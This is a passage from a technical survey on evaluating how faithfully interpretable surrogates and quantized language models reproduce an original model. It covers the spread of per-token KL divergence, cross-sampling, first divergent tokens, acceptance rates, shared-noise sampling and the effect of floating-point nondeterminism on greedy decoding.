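These findings suggest that how much errors grow depends on what the later text needs from the earlier text. A running sum needs the previous total, while the next paragraph of an essay may need only the topic. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. It represents a task as a table of how much each pair of tokens reveal about each other, given the prompt and all the other tokens. In code, most of these links are short, so an error mainly affects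 nearby tokens. In poetry, rhyme and tone connect distant lines, so one early error can affect the whole text.

The theory assumes much of what a test would need to establish, namely that later tokens never undo an error and that the harm passed on is proportional to the strength of the link. The supporting data are correlations between token positions in 32-token samples from five benchmarks, which don't measure how errors spread. The code example is also debatable, since a misnamed function can break a call hundreds of lines away. A researcher can still use the idea by computing the excess accumulated error separately for code, arithmetic and prose, because a single average might hide growth in one of them.

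Unlike an ordinary language model, a surrogate has replacement parts that must keep working on the text its own mistakes produce. The SAEs that failed just past position 128 show that replacement parts can fail where the original model has no trouble. Transcoders that have learned to cancel one another's errors might also fail on text the surrogate generates, and measuring the excess on the surrogate's own rollouts would test this.

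Sinha and colleagues' method of rewriting the past could be adapted to find the cause of any excess. A researcher takes a few hundred tokens from a surrogate's rollout and an equally long stretch that the original wrote for the same prompt, then lets the original continue both, so the surrogate can add no new mistakes. The researcher then compares the divergence between the two models on each continuation. If it starts higher after the surrogate's stretch but falls back within a few tokens, the surrogate recovers once it stops making mistakes. If it stays higher for the rest of the continuation, the earlier mistakes are enough to sustain the divergence. If it is the same on both continuations while the sums or facts in the text get worse, the surrogate is following the original faithfully from a bad starting point, and the researcher can look for the first mistake. The first token where the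 two models' texts differ isn't necessarily a mistake, because rounding differences can make even two runs of the same model produce different text.

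## Reporting the spread of per-token divergence and finding the tokens that matter

A surrogate can match its original almost perfectly at most positions in a text and differ sharply at a few. Papers often report only the average over all positions, which hides this. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, passes one layer's activations at a time through sparse features and reports the mean output KL. Reporting the spread as well would need no extra runs, because computing the mean already requires the KL at every position.

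### Two surrogates with the same mean

Suppose a researcher scores two surrogates on 1,000 tokens. Surrogate A has a KL of 0.001 nats at 990 tokens and 2.0 nats at the other ten. Surrogate B has a KL of 0.021 nats at every token.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.021 nats | 0.021 nats |
| Median | 0.001 nats | 0.021 nats |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.0 nats | 0.021 nats |
| Share of the total in the top 1% of tokens | 95% | 1% |

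If the original wrote the text, summing the per-token KLs by the chain rule estimates the forward sequence-level KL at about 21 nats for both surrogates, but their rollouts would go wrong in different ways. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.021 limits the total variation distance to about 0.10, so B could pick a different token from the original at up to 100 of the 1,000 positions, even if the two models' random draws are coordinated to match as often as possible. A could differ at no more than 32. But at its ten bad positions, A gives the tokens that the original would pick only about a seventh of the probability that the original gives them (e⁻² ≈ 0.14, as a geometric mean). Work on improving A should therefore start with those ten positions, while B needs slightly better components throughout.

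A's mean is also hard to estimate, because the sample mean depends almost entirely on how many large values the sample contains. The standard deviation of A's values is 0.199 nats. With 1,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the mean is 0.199/√1000 = 0.0063 nats, or 30% of the mean, and reducing it to 3% takes 100,000 tokens. A sample of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no large values, in which case the researcher would report a mean of 0.001 nats.

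### What to report

A report should include the mean per-token divergence, because the chain rule relates the mean, not the median, to the sequence-level KL. Dropping outliers before averaging would break that relation. The report should also give the median, several upper percentiles, the maximum, and the share of the total divergence that comes from the 1% of tokens with the highest divergence.

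A single percentile can mislead. A's 98th percentile is 0.001 nats and its 99.5th is 2.0, so a reader's impression would depend heavily on which one was reported. The maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, so it means little without the number of tokens. The top 1% share is easier to compare across tests. It is 1% when all values are equal and about 5.6% when they follow an exponential distribution, the standard example of a tail that fades quickly.

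These figures need confidence intervals, and tokens in one document, like tokens in one rollout, are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and often a difficulty. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often a lightly quantized Qwen3-8B had a different top token from the original model on the original's answers to 15 prompts. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 3.9% across prompts. The answers were only a few hundred tokens long, so chance explains part of that range, but probably not all of it.

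The remedy is again to resample whole texts, which here are documents. A program draws documents with replacement until it has as many as the test contained, recomputes every statistic on them, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Suppose A's 1,000 tokens came from ten documents of equal length, and all ten large values were in one document. Resampling single tokens would give an interval for the mean of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Resampling documents gives 0.001 to 0.061, because a draw may include that document three times or not at all. The wider interval is the appropriate one for conclusions about new documents.

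At the other end of the distribution, rounding can make the values inaccurate. KL is a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when two distributions are close, so small rounding errors in the terms can be larger than the KL itself. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared PyTorch's KL functions with exact references. For a range of standard one-variable distributions, over 85% of 32-bit results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened near 10⁻³, where A's median lies. At still smaller divergences, about 30% of the results were negative. The usual advice is to set negative values to zero, but this doesn't correct the many wrong positive values.

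For language models, Yang and colleagues compute KL from the models' raw scores instead of from rounded probabilities, and add Q(x) − P(x) to each term:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) − P(x) + Q(x)]

The additions sum to zero over the vocabulary, and no term can now be negative. When P(x) and Q(x) are very close, a series expansion replaces the subtraction. These changes matter for the median of a very good surrogate and for any count of positions where the two models "agree exactly", but they have little effect on the mean or the upper percentiles.

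### Very uneven, or heavy-tailed

A's distribution is not *heavy-tailed* in the strict sense, because none of its values exceeds 2 nats. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of values above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−λx) for every positive λ. One example is a power law, where that share is proportional to x^(−α). If α is below 2, the power law's variance is infinite and the usual standard error has no meaning.

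Per-token KL probably never follows a true power law either, because a network whose scores stay within a fixed range gives every token at least some minimum probability, which limits how large the KL can get. The values may still resemble a power law over the range that occurs. If they do, a plot of the share of tokens above x against x, with both axes logarithmic, will show a straight line. The line should hold over at least a factor of a hundred in x before anyone relies on it.

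Published summaries don't contain enough data for such a plot. For one model compressed to about four bits per weight, *ApexQuant* (2026) reports a mean KL of 0.054 nats and a 99.9th percentile of 1.99. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a 99.9th percentile of only 0.37, so the values are far more uneven than that. These two figures don't establish that the tail is heavy, however, because a mixture of two exponentials also fits them, and its tail is not heavy. In that mixture, 97% of tokens average 0.038 nats and 3% average 0.585.

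In other quantized models, divergence looks more evenly spread across tokens. In *BiLoCo* (2026), which compares two compression methods on three models, the 99th percentile is 1.9 to 5.4 times the mean, compared with 4.6 for an exponential distribution. But a low ratio could mean either that the values are fairly even or that the large ones are so rare that they all lie beyond the 99th percentile while still raising the mean. The share of total divergence in the top 1% of tokens would distinguish these cases.

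It is less clear whether the tail would change a decision. In *ApexQuant*, the 99.9th percentile and the mean agreed on the two leading methods in seven of eight comparisons. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions of the first model, benchmark score had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the mean KL, −0.69 with the median and −0.75 with the 99th percentile. Among the versions closest to the original, all three correlations were near zero.

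So the mean ranks quantized models about as well as any other measure, which is the best argument for reporting it alone. But quantized versions of one model differ mostly in how much precision they have lost, so their median, mean and tail may well rise together. SAEs, transcoders and sets of weight components remove different things from the network. Two of them could easily differ as A and B do, and nobody has published figures that rule this out.

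### Measured distributions

The most detailed published distributions of per-token divergence compare ordinary language models. In *LightReasoner*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an "expert" model trained on mathematics and a weaker "amateur" over the expert's solutions to school mathematics problems. The KL divergence between the two models was below 0.1 nats at 60% of tokens and above 0.4 at 20%. It averaged 1.99 nats where their top tokens differed and 0.166 where they agreed. It still exceeded 0.4 at 10% of the positions where the top tokens agreed, and counting changes in the top token would miss these positions.

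These figures also limit how concentrated the divergence could have been. If they all describe the same tokens, the two models' top tokens must have differed at 11% of positions or more, and those positions carried at least about 60% of the total divergence. That is uneven, but much less concentrated than having 95% of the divergence in the top 1% of positions. An expert and an amateur differ in skill throughout a solution, but a decent surrogate and its original should not.

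*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models of up to 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed for training. At the end of training, KL was higher on rare tokens and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on frequent tokens and function words. On rare tokens, it was even higher than before training, when every model's predictions were nearly uniform. The spread of KL across contexts also grew as the models learned to use context. The test text contained only 4,662 tokens, and a sample of that size would leave a standard error of 14% on A's mean.

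These seed comparisons suggest checking which tokens have high KL for a surrogate. If they are mainly rare names and technical terms, the surrogate's errors fall where even two training runs of the same model disagree. High KL on "the" or a closing bracket would be more specific to the surrogate.

Divergence is even more concentrated when developers change a model slightly. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL from each distribution to the midpoint between the two. Divergence was near zero at over 98% of positions with a training recipe called SimpleRL, and at over 83% with a less restrictive recipe called DAPO. Average divergence was higher at the start of an answer and, to a lesser degree, at the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model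 to imitate given answers, changed many more positions.

Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The researchers chose it partly so that extreme values would not dominate their averages. That is sensible for counting changed positions, but it also compresses the tail of large values, so KL divergence is the better measure of how bad the worst positions are.

### The little that exists for interpretable surrogates

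For SAEs, the fullest evidence is the 2024 comparison of GPT-2 small's SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activations. It includes histograms of per-token KL for every layer. The whole distribution was higher for the reconstructions than for the random points, so a few outliers do not explain why the reconstructions did more harm. In a closer test at one position in many texts, the damage varied widely, with many reconstructions doing about as much as random points and many doing far more.

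In the same tests, the extra damage did not correlate with how common a token was. It correlated most strongly with the extra damage at other layers, which suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs regardless of layer. But the same token could do badly in one context and well in another, so a list of bad tokens would not help much.

Two other papers give related but less direct results. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines reconstruction error token by token and finds that larger SAEs fail on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. If output KL behaves similarly, making an SAE bigger would lower the mean without improving the worst positions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of SAEs, finds that reconstruction error rises steeply from near zero over the first few tokens of a text, but the increase in the model's loss was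 so noisy that the effect of position was hard to measure. Very uneven per-token values would produce such noise.

Published percentiles of per-token KL are even harder to find for transcoders and decomposed weights. Hu and colleagues identified the words whose predictions changed most when they removed groups of adapter features, but this describes the removed features, not the surrogate's errors. Most of what follows therefore comes from quantized models and models of different sizes.

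### Branching words

In a reasoning model, large divergences are concentrated at words that can change the direction of the argument. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to three bits per weight. They ran both versions on the same contexts from a set of 500 mathematics problems, then averaged the KL for each word that the compressed model had sampled at least 50 times. "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe" had some of the highest averages, while mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest.

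Accuracy fell from 85.6% for the original model to 47.0% for the compressed one, and the average response grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the compressed model reached the right result partway through but did not give it as the final answer. The original did this 19 times.

KL also correlated with the original's entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A small disturbance can move a lot of probability when several tokens have similar scores, but it changes little when the original is nearly certain. "Wait" tends to appear at uncertain positions, so its high KL does not necessarily mean that compression damaged anything specific to hesitation. To test whether a surrogate has a special problem with branching words, a researcher should compare them with other words at positions of similar entropy.

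*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) shows why KL is worth plotting against the original model's entropy. Protein language models predict the next piece of an amino-acid sequence as other language models predict words. Of the four models tested this way after 4-bit quantization, ProtGPT2 had its highest KL where the original was fairly uncertain, while ProteinGLM had its highest KL where the original was most confident. The second pattern is more alarming in a surrogate, because the surrogate takes probability away from tokens to which the original gave high probability.

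Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning model's branching words mattered by lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words during generation. Across several compressed versions of the model, responses became 12% to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy held steady or improved. Lowering the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Lowering the scores of the 50 tokens with the *lowest* KL made responses up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy by up to 9.5%.

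That last result is a reason for caution about using KL to find the tokens that matter. The two models agreed almost perfectly on mathematical symbols, which a solution needs. KL at a token measures how much the models disagree there, not how much the rest of the text depends on that token.

### Large divergences that change nothing

Many disagreements are only about wording. *R2R* (Fu, Ge et al., 2025) compared reasoning models of 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger one. Their top tokens differed at 10.8% of positions. At each of these, Fu and colleagues inserted the small model's token, let the large model finish the sentence, and had another language model judge whether the meaning differed from that of the large model's own sentence. The meaning was judged to have changed in fewer than half of these cases, or 4.9% of all tokens. This share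 of all tokens ranged by task from 2.8% in mathematics to 9.7% in general question answering.

A judge that reads one sentence might miss a consequence that appears a page later. As a check, Fu and colleagues took 17 competition problems that the large model had solved and let the small model write wherever the judge had found no real difference. The mixed text still reached the correct answer on 16 of them. The sample is small, but more of the solutions should have failed if the judge had often been wrong.

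Outcomes can also change little when divergences are large and frequent. ProteinGLM had by far the highest KL of the four models for which Zeisler and colleagues measured it, yet the predicted structures of its generated proteins were nearly the same before and after quantization. One measure, similarity to known proteins, did fall, but it also fell for ProLLaMA, which had the lowest KL. They measured KL on natural proteins and predicted structures from sequences the models generated, so the two tests covered different contexts.

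Even when outcomes change, KL gives little indication of whether they improve. Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on five quantized models' own answers to programming problems and found that the typical KL was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as high on failed answers as on correct ones. When exactly one of two models solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. KL did correlate with the number of problems on which a quantized model and the original got different results, in either direction. That correlation was 0.94 among the versions of one model closest to the original, and 0.55 for the other model.

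This is a serious weakness of KL for choosing a compressed model, but it matters much less for testing a surrogate, because a surrogate that solves a problem the original fails is as unfaithful as one that fails a problem the original solves.

### Cross-sampling

To find out which disagreements matter, a researcher can change them and see what happens to the finished text. *Sparse but Critical* calls its version of this *cross-sampling*. One model writes the answer, and the other steps in at selected positions:

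1. Both models read the text so far, and a program computes the divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is below a threshold, the writing model draws the next token. If it is above, the other model draws it.
3. The token joins the text, and both models read the longer text.
4. Once the other model has stepped in a set number of times, the writing model finishes the answer alone.
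5. The program scores the finished answer.

Repeating the procedure with increasing limits on the number of interventions shows how quickly the result changes. Some interventions have no effect because the other model draws the same token the writing model would have drawn, so the study also reports a count of only the tokens that changed.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME competition problems, with 32 answers per problem. "Base" is the model before reinforcement learning.

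| Training recipe | Writing model | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Changing a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's gain, or to remove that gain from the trained model. On the 2025 problems, changing 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, above the trained model's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, so no single token accounted for the whole change, although even the first few interventions had a measurable effect.

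The procedure does not guarantee this outcome, because the small divergences that remain could add up and spoil the result. The study's bound on the mixed text's divergence, which holds for KL and for a variant of Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows by up to the threshold at each token. The thresholds for this model were between 0.03 and 0.1. Even at 0.03, the bound passes ln 2, the largest value the Jensen–Shannon variant can take, after about 23 tokens, and the answers ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

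As a control, the study replaced the base model's tokens with the DAPO-trained model's at random positions during generation. Accuracy rose only slowly. This supports the claim that the selected positions matter, but the control is weaker than it looks because it counts interventions that changed nothing. The two models usually agree at random positions, so most of the random interventions must have left the text unchanged. A fairer control would change the same number of tokens, at positions chosen randomly from those where the two models had drawn different tokens.

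The finding that many differences are harmless is also in tension with the cross-sampling test in *Sparse but Critical*. Most of the base model's substitutions in that test looked plausible, and many seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, yet together they ruined the answers. This may be because different models wrote the important tokens in the two tests. In Fu and colleagues' test, a strong model finished each sentence and wrote every token that the judge thought important. In the cross-sampling test, the base model's substitutions included the important ones, which a reader can't identify by looking at word pairs. Dozens of small changes may also have a combined effect that a single change would not.

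### Running the test on a surrogate

The same procedure works for an original model and its surrogate, although there appears to be no published case with an interpretable surrogate. The researcher needs prompts whose responses a program can score, for example by correctness, refusal or length. Each model first answers every prompt alone, many times. If the two models score the same, there is no gap on that measure for cross-sampling to explain, and the researcher should pick another measure or stop.

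A researcher can choose the threshold by looking at the distribution of per-token divergence. For surrogate A, any threshold between 0.001 and 2.0 nats selects the ten bad positions. Real distributions will rarely have such a clear gap, so the researcher should try several thresholds, such as the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The choice will be somewhat arbitrary where many positions have similar divergences.

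Researchers can test whether a few corrections restore the original's behaviour by having the surrogate generate text and replacing some of its tokens with the original's. Suppose the original solves 60% of the problems, the surrogate solves 40%, and correcting five tokens per answer brings the surrogate to 58%. Most of the damage then comes from a few token choices, and the researcher can look up which replaced parts were active there. If the score only recovers after hundreds of corrections, the damage is spread across many tokens.

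The reverse test, in which the original generates the text and the surrogate chooses some of the tokens, measures how much harm the surrogate's choices do when the original continues from them. If the original's score stays at 60%, it can recover from those choices. The surrogate may still fail on its own, because its components may handle an unusual context less well. A large gap between the results in the two directions would suggest that the surrogate recovers poorly.

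Both directions need the control with an equal number of changed tokens and confidence intervals computed by resampling whole problems. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and 32 answers to the same problem provide little information about other problems. The computation is at least double that of an ordinary rollout, because both models must process every token. If a surrogate is slow to run, only a short list of prompts may be feasible.

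Cross-sampling would find nothing useful in surrogate B. All its positions have the same KL, so any threshold selects either every position or none. B's fault is made up of a thousand small errors, with no critical tokens. The two-rate error model, with its few risky key tokens among many safe ones, therefore describes surrogates like A much better than those like B.

The test also cannot measure how errors grow when the surrogate writes alone, because each correction removes an error from which the surrogate might not have recovered. The results also depend on the score used. Tokens that make no difference to a numerical answer may still change the tone of an explanation, or whether it mentions a doubt. A successful correction shows where the surrogate went wrong but not why. The cause may be a part of the surrogate that failed at that position, or an error in the activations at an earlier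 position that attention carried forward.

Percentiles computed on the original's text can miss rare failures. On that text, the surrogate that gets stuck on stray brackets would have a normal median, a normal 99.9th percentile and most likely a normal maximum. Percentiles describe only the contexts in the sample, so a researcher should compute them on the surrogate's rollouts as well as on the original's.

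## Comparing two continuations token by token

Another way to test a surrogate in generation is to give it and the original model the same prompt, let each write its own continuation, and count the tokens before the two texts first differ. This count is easier to picture than a sum of nats. How to interpret it depends on whether the models decode greedily or sample.

### Where two greedy texts part

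Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a perfect copy would write exactly the original's text. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to define two measures for compressed models. The *first divergent token* is the first position at which two continuations of the same prompt differ, and the paper reports the number of matching tokens before it. The *share of divergent tokens* is the fraction of positions in the original's text where the other model's most probable token differs from the one in the text.

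Neither measure requires the surrogate to generate text. The original generates a greedy continuation, the surrogate processes it in a single pass, and a program marks every position where the surrogate's top token differs from the original's. The first mark is where the surrogate would have diverged in free generation, because it would have produced the same tokens up to that point. The later marks don't describe the surrogate's own text, since it would then be continuing from different tokens. They count the further corrections needed for the surrogate to keep reproducing the original's text, but only a test such as cross-sampling can show which corrections matter.

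The usual score for compressed models is *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. Deiseroth and colleagues compared perplexity with their own measures by rounding 16 of the weight matrices in Llama-2-7B to four bits, choosing the 16 by three different criteria. The original model's perplexity was 5.472.

| Criterion for choosing the 16 matrices | Perplexity | Matching tokens before the first difference |
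|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 5.511 | 45 |
| Perplexity on the original's greedy text | 5.476 | 137 |
| First divergent token | 5.475 | 205 |

The last two versions differ by only 0.001 in perplexity, or about 0.0002 nats of loss, yet one follows the original for 50% longer than the other. The version in the bottom row had an advantage because it was built using the measure in the last column as its criterion, but no one could have predicted the gap from the perplexities. Such differences did not show up in benchmark scores either. Storing all the matrices in eight bits with a common method gave an average benchmark score of 50.81, against 50.79 for the original, although the greedily decoded texts diverged after 36 tokens on average.

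Deiseroth and colleagues also prove that two models can have almost the same perplexity but disagree on the top token at every position. The proof uses a text in which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied throughout. No real text is like that, so the result describes a worst case.

The surrogate's perplexity on the original's greedy text limits how many tokens can diverge. Where the surrogate's most likely token differs from the original's, the surrogate gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens therefore means that at most 144 tokens diverge. A high perplexity doesn't imply that any tokens diverge, since a model compared with itself has no divergent tokens even when its probability is spread over many tokens.

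All this evidence comes from compressed models. For present interpretable surrogates, the first divergent token may come too early to be very useful. Hu and colleagues' smaller reasoning surrogate had a different top token from the original model at 9.2% of positions. If these disagreements were independent, its greedy text would match the original's for about ten tokens on average, and two surrogates of somewhat different quality would be hard to tell apart. The share of divergent tokens separates such surrogates better because it uses every position. For very good surrogates, the average position of the first divergent token understates how late the texts diverge, because a continuation that never diverges is counted only at its full length. Plotting the share of prompts whose continuations still match at each length avoids this problem.

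### Why independent samples are a poor test

With sampling, even two runs of the same model soon differ. If the next-token distribution is P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), two independent draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If every position had this distribution, two runs of the original model would match for about 1.2 tokens on average before differing. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) points out that two models with similar distributions over whole responses can likewise give contradictory answers by chance.

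The rate of agreement between independent samples doesn't measure fidelity. A surrogate that always picked the first token would agree with the original's sample 70% of the time, while an exact copy would agree only 54% of the time. Ranking surrogates by this rate would therefore place one that had lost all the original's variety above an exact copy.

To remove the effect of chance, a program has to coordinate the two draws without changing either model's probabilities. How often can it make the two models produce the same token?

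### The acceptance rate

No coordination can make both models pick token x more often than the less willing of the two would pick it alone. The probability that both pick x is therefore at most the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and the probability that they agree at all is at most

Σ min(P(x), Q(x)).

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the absolute difference between them. Both distributions sum to one, so the total is

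½ (1 + 1) − ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = 1 − TV,

which is the acceptance rate. Its name comes from a method for making language models write faster.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model generates several tokens and the large target model then checks them all in one pass. The program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the target and draft models give x. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafted tokens and draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model gives more probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference.

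For P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the program always accepts the first and third tokens, and accepts the second two times in three. It therefore accepts 0.6 + 0.3 × ⅔ + 0.1 = 0.9 of the drafts, which equals 1 − TV. After a rejection it always writes the first token, because that is the only one with a higher probability under P than under Q. This raises the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and makes the output follow P exactly. *LK Losses* (2026) shows that, in general, averaging min(1, P/Q) over the draft model's choices yields Σ min(P, Q). The accept rule therefore reaches the upper limit for any scheme at a single position.

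If the rate is α at every position, the number of matching tokens before the first mismatch averages α/(1 − α). At a rate of 0.99, the average is 99 tokens, and the chance of 1,000 matching tokens in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At 0.999, the average is 999 tokens and the chance is 37%.

An average acceptance rate can mislead because rates vary between prompts. If the rate is 1 on half the prompts and 0.98 on the other half, the average is again 0.99, but every continuation in the first half matches to the end, whatever its length. A report should therefore give the acceptance rate per prompt as well as overall.

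### Shared noise

Reaching the acceptance rate exactly requires both distributions at once, which means running the two models side by side. A slightly weaker kind of coordination needs only a common list of random numbers. It rests on the *Gumbel-max trick*, which *Gumbel Machine* (2026) explains as a way of separating the randomness of sampling from the model. For each token x in the vocabulary, a program draws a number U(x) evenly between 0 and 1, turns it into G(x) = −ln(−ln U(x)), and picks the token with the largest value of

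ln P(x) + G(x).

A token picked this way follows the distribution P exactly. The program can then store the values of G and reuse them with Q. Each model still samples correctly from its own distribution, but a token with a favorable value of G is more likely to be picked by both.

The two models both pick token i with probability 1 / Σ_j max(P(j)/P(i), Q(j)/Q(i)), a formula that *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses in a proof about AI agents. Summed over the three tokens in the example, it gives an agreement probability of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.091 = 0.891, close to the optimal 0.9. In general, agreement is at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). This bound holds at each new token as long as the texts have matched so far, so a total variation of 0.01 at every position guarantees an average of at least 49.5 matching tokens before the first mismatch, half of what the acceptance rate would allow. In practice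 the loss is usually smaller. According to *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), Gumbel sampling often comes close to the optimum.

Two programs given the same random seed may still choose different tokens much more often than the difference in their probabilities requires. Some samplers lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line and draw a single point on it. Suppose P gives ten tokens 0.1 each, and Q moves 0.05 from the last token to the first. The acceptance rate is 0.95, but every boundary between tokens shifts by 0.05, so the same point selects the same token only 55% of the time. Adding the same Gumbel noise to both programs' log-probabilities and choosing the highest-scoring token from each raises the agreement to 91%.

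The interpretability study *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) used this method on altered models. It starts from an existing sentence, such as one from Wikipedia, and infers noise that would have made the unaltered model generate it. It then reuses that noise in a model after an intervention, such as an edit to a stored fact, and measures the edit distance between the two sentences. An intervention that changed only its target should leave unrelated sentences almost unchanged. A surrogate is also an altered copy of a model, so researchers can apply the same procedure to it and choose which sentences to test.

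Shared noise also makes score comparisons more precise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that it can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models reliably on benchmarks. Shared noise helps less after the texts diverge. If one text gains a word, each later random number is used to choose neighbouring words in the two texts instead of the same word, which removes most of the coordination.

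### Acceptance rate as a target for compression

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* uses the acceptance rate as a standard for compressed models. Its *expected acceptance rate* is the average of Σ min(P, Q) over positions in a sample of text, counting only the original model's ten most likely tokens at each position. As the formula is written, leaving out the other tokens can only lower the score. A compressed model counts as "distribution-lossless" if it scores about 0.99 or more. A search program estimates how much each layer's precision affects the score, then looks for the smallest model that meets the target.

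Four models met their acceptance-rate targets of 0.985 to 0.99 at averages of 5.0 to 6.6 bits per weight. Keeping 99% of the benchmark scores took only 3.3 to 4.7 bits, so the acceptance rate is the stricter test. A four-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of the original's benchmark scores but had an acceptance rate of 0.954. If that rate were constant, two coordinated texts would diverge after about 21 tokens.

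The study checked greedy choices on 15 answers by Qwen3-8B. The compressed version had an acceptance rate of 0.99, but its top token differed from the original model's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. The top tokens can differ at more than 1% of positions because a small change in probabilities can reverse a near-tie. For example, the distributions (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) and (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) have an acceptance rate of 0.99 but different top tokens.

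The study concludes that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences, because the 124 differences are spread evenly over the answers. The check can't support this, because the compressed model never read a token of its own. It supports only the narrower claim that length alone doesn't make the model worse. The study also describes all the differences as stylistic, with none affecting a fact, but it looked at single tokens and didn't let the compressed model continue from any of them. Each of the 15 answers contained at least one difference, so the compressed model would have departed from all of them in free greedy generation.

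A high acceptance rate on the original's text is also weak evidence that a surrogate has no rare faults. The surrogate that gets stuck on stray brackets has a rate of 0.999 on that text, well above the target, but 63% of its 1,000-token rollouts go wrong. Nobody appears to have published acceptance rates for SAEs, transcoders or decomposed weights, although they can be calculated from the same probabilities as per-token KL.

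### The noise floor

Two greedy runs of the same model on the same prompt often differ, though in principle they should be identical. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen.

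*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) used Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to generate 1,000 continuations of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. This produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continuations began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs matched to the end less than 8% of the time.

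The cause was the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handled together. It varies with how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slowed generation from 26 to 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model.

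Rounding can also change scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The largest variation was for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups and response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Nine points is fewer than three of the 30 AIME problems, and on the 500 problems of MATH500 the standard deviation was one point. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME.

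These results come from runs in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps few significant digits. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for single greedy runs. This matters for interpretable surrogates because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the original that Hu and colleagues' smaller surrogate reproduces. If a researcher compared the two with one greedy run each, in BF16 and on different machines, a gap of several points could come from rounding alone.

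In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts. The texts diverged mostly where the top two tokens were almost tied. In TinyLlama, a small model, the rounding error accumulated inside the network was about the same whether or not the texts diverged, and 30 of 59 divergences happened at exact ties in BF16.

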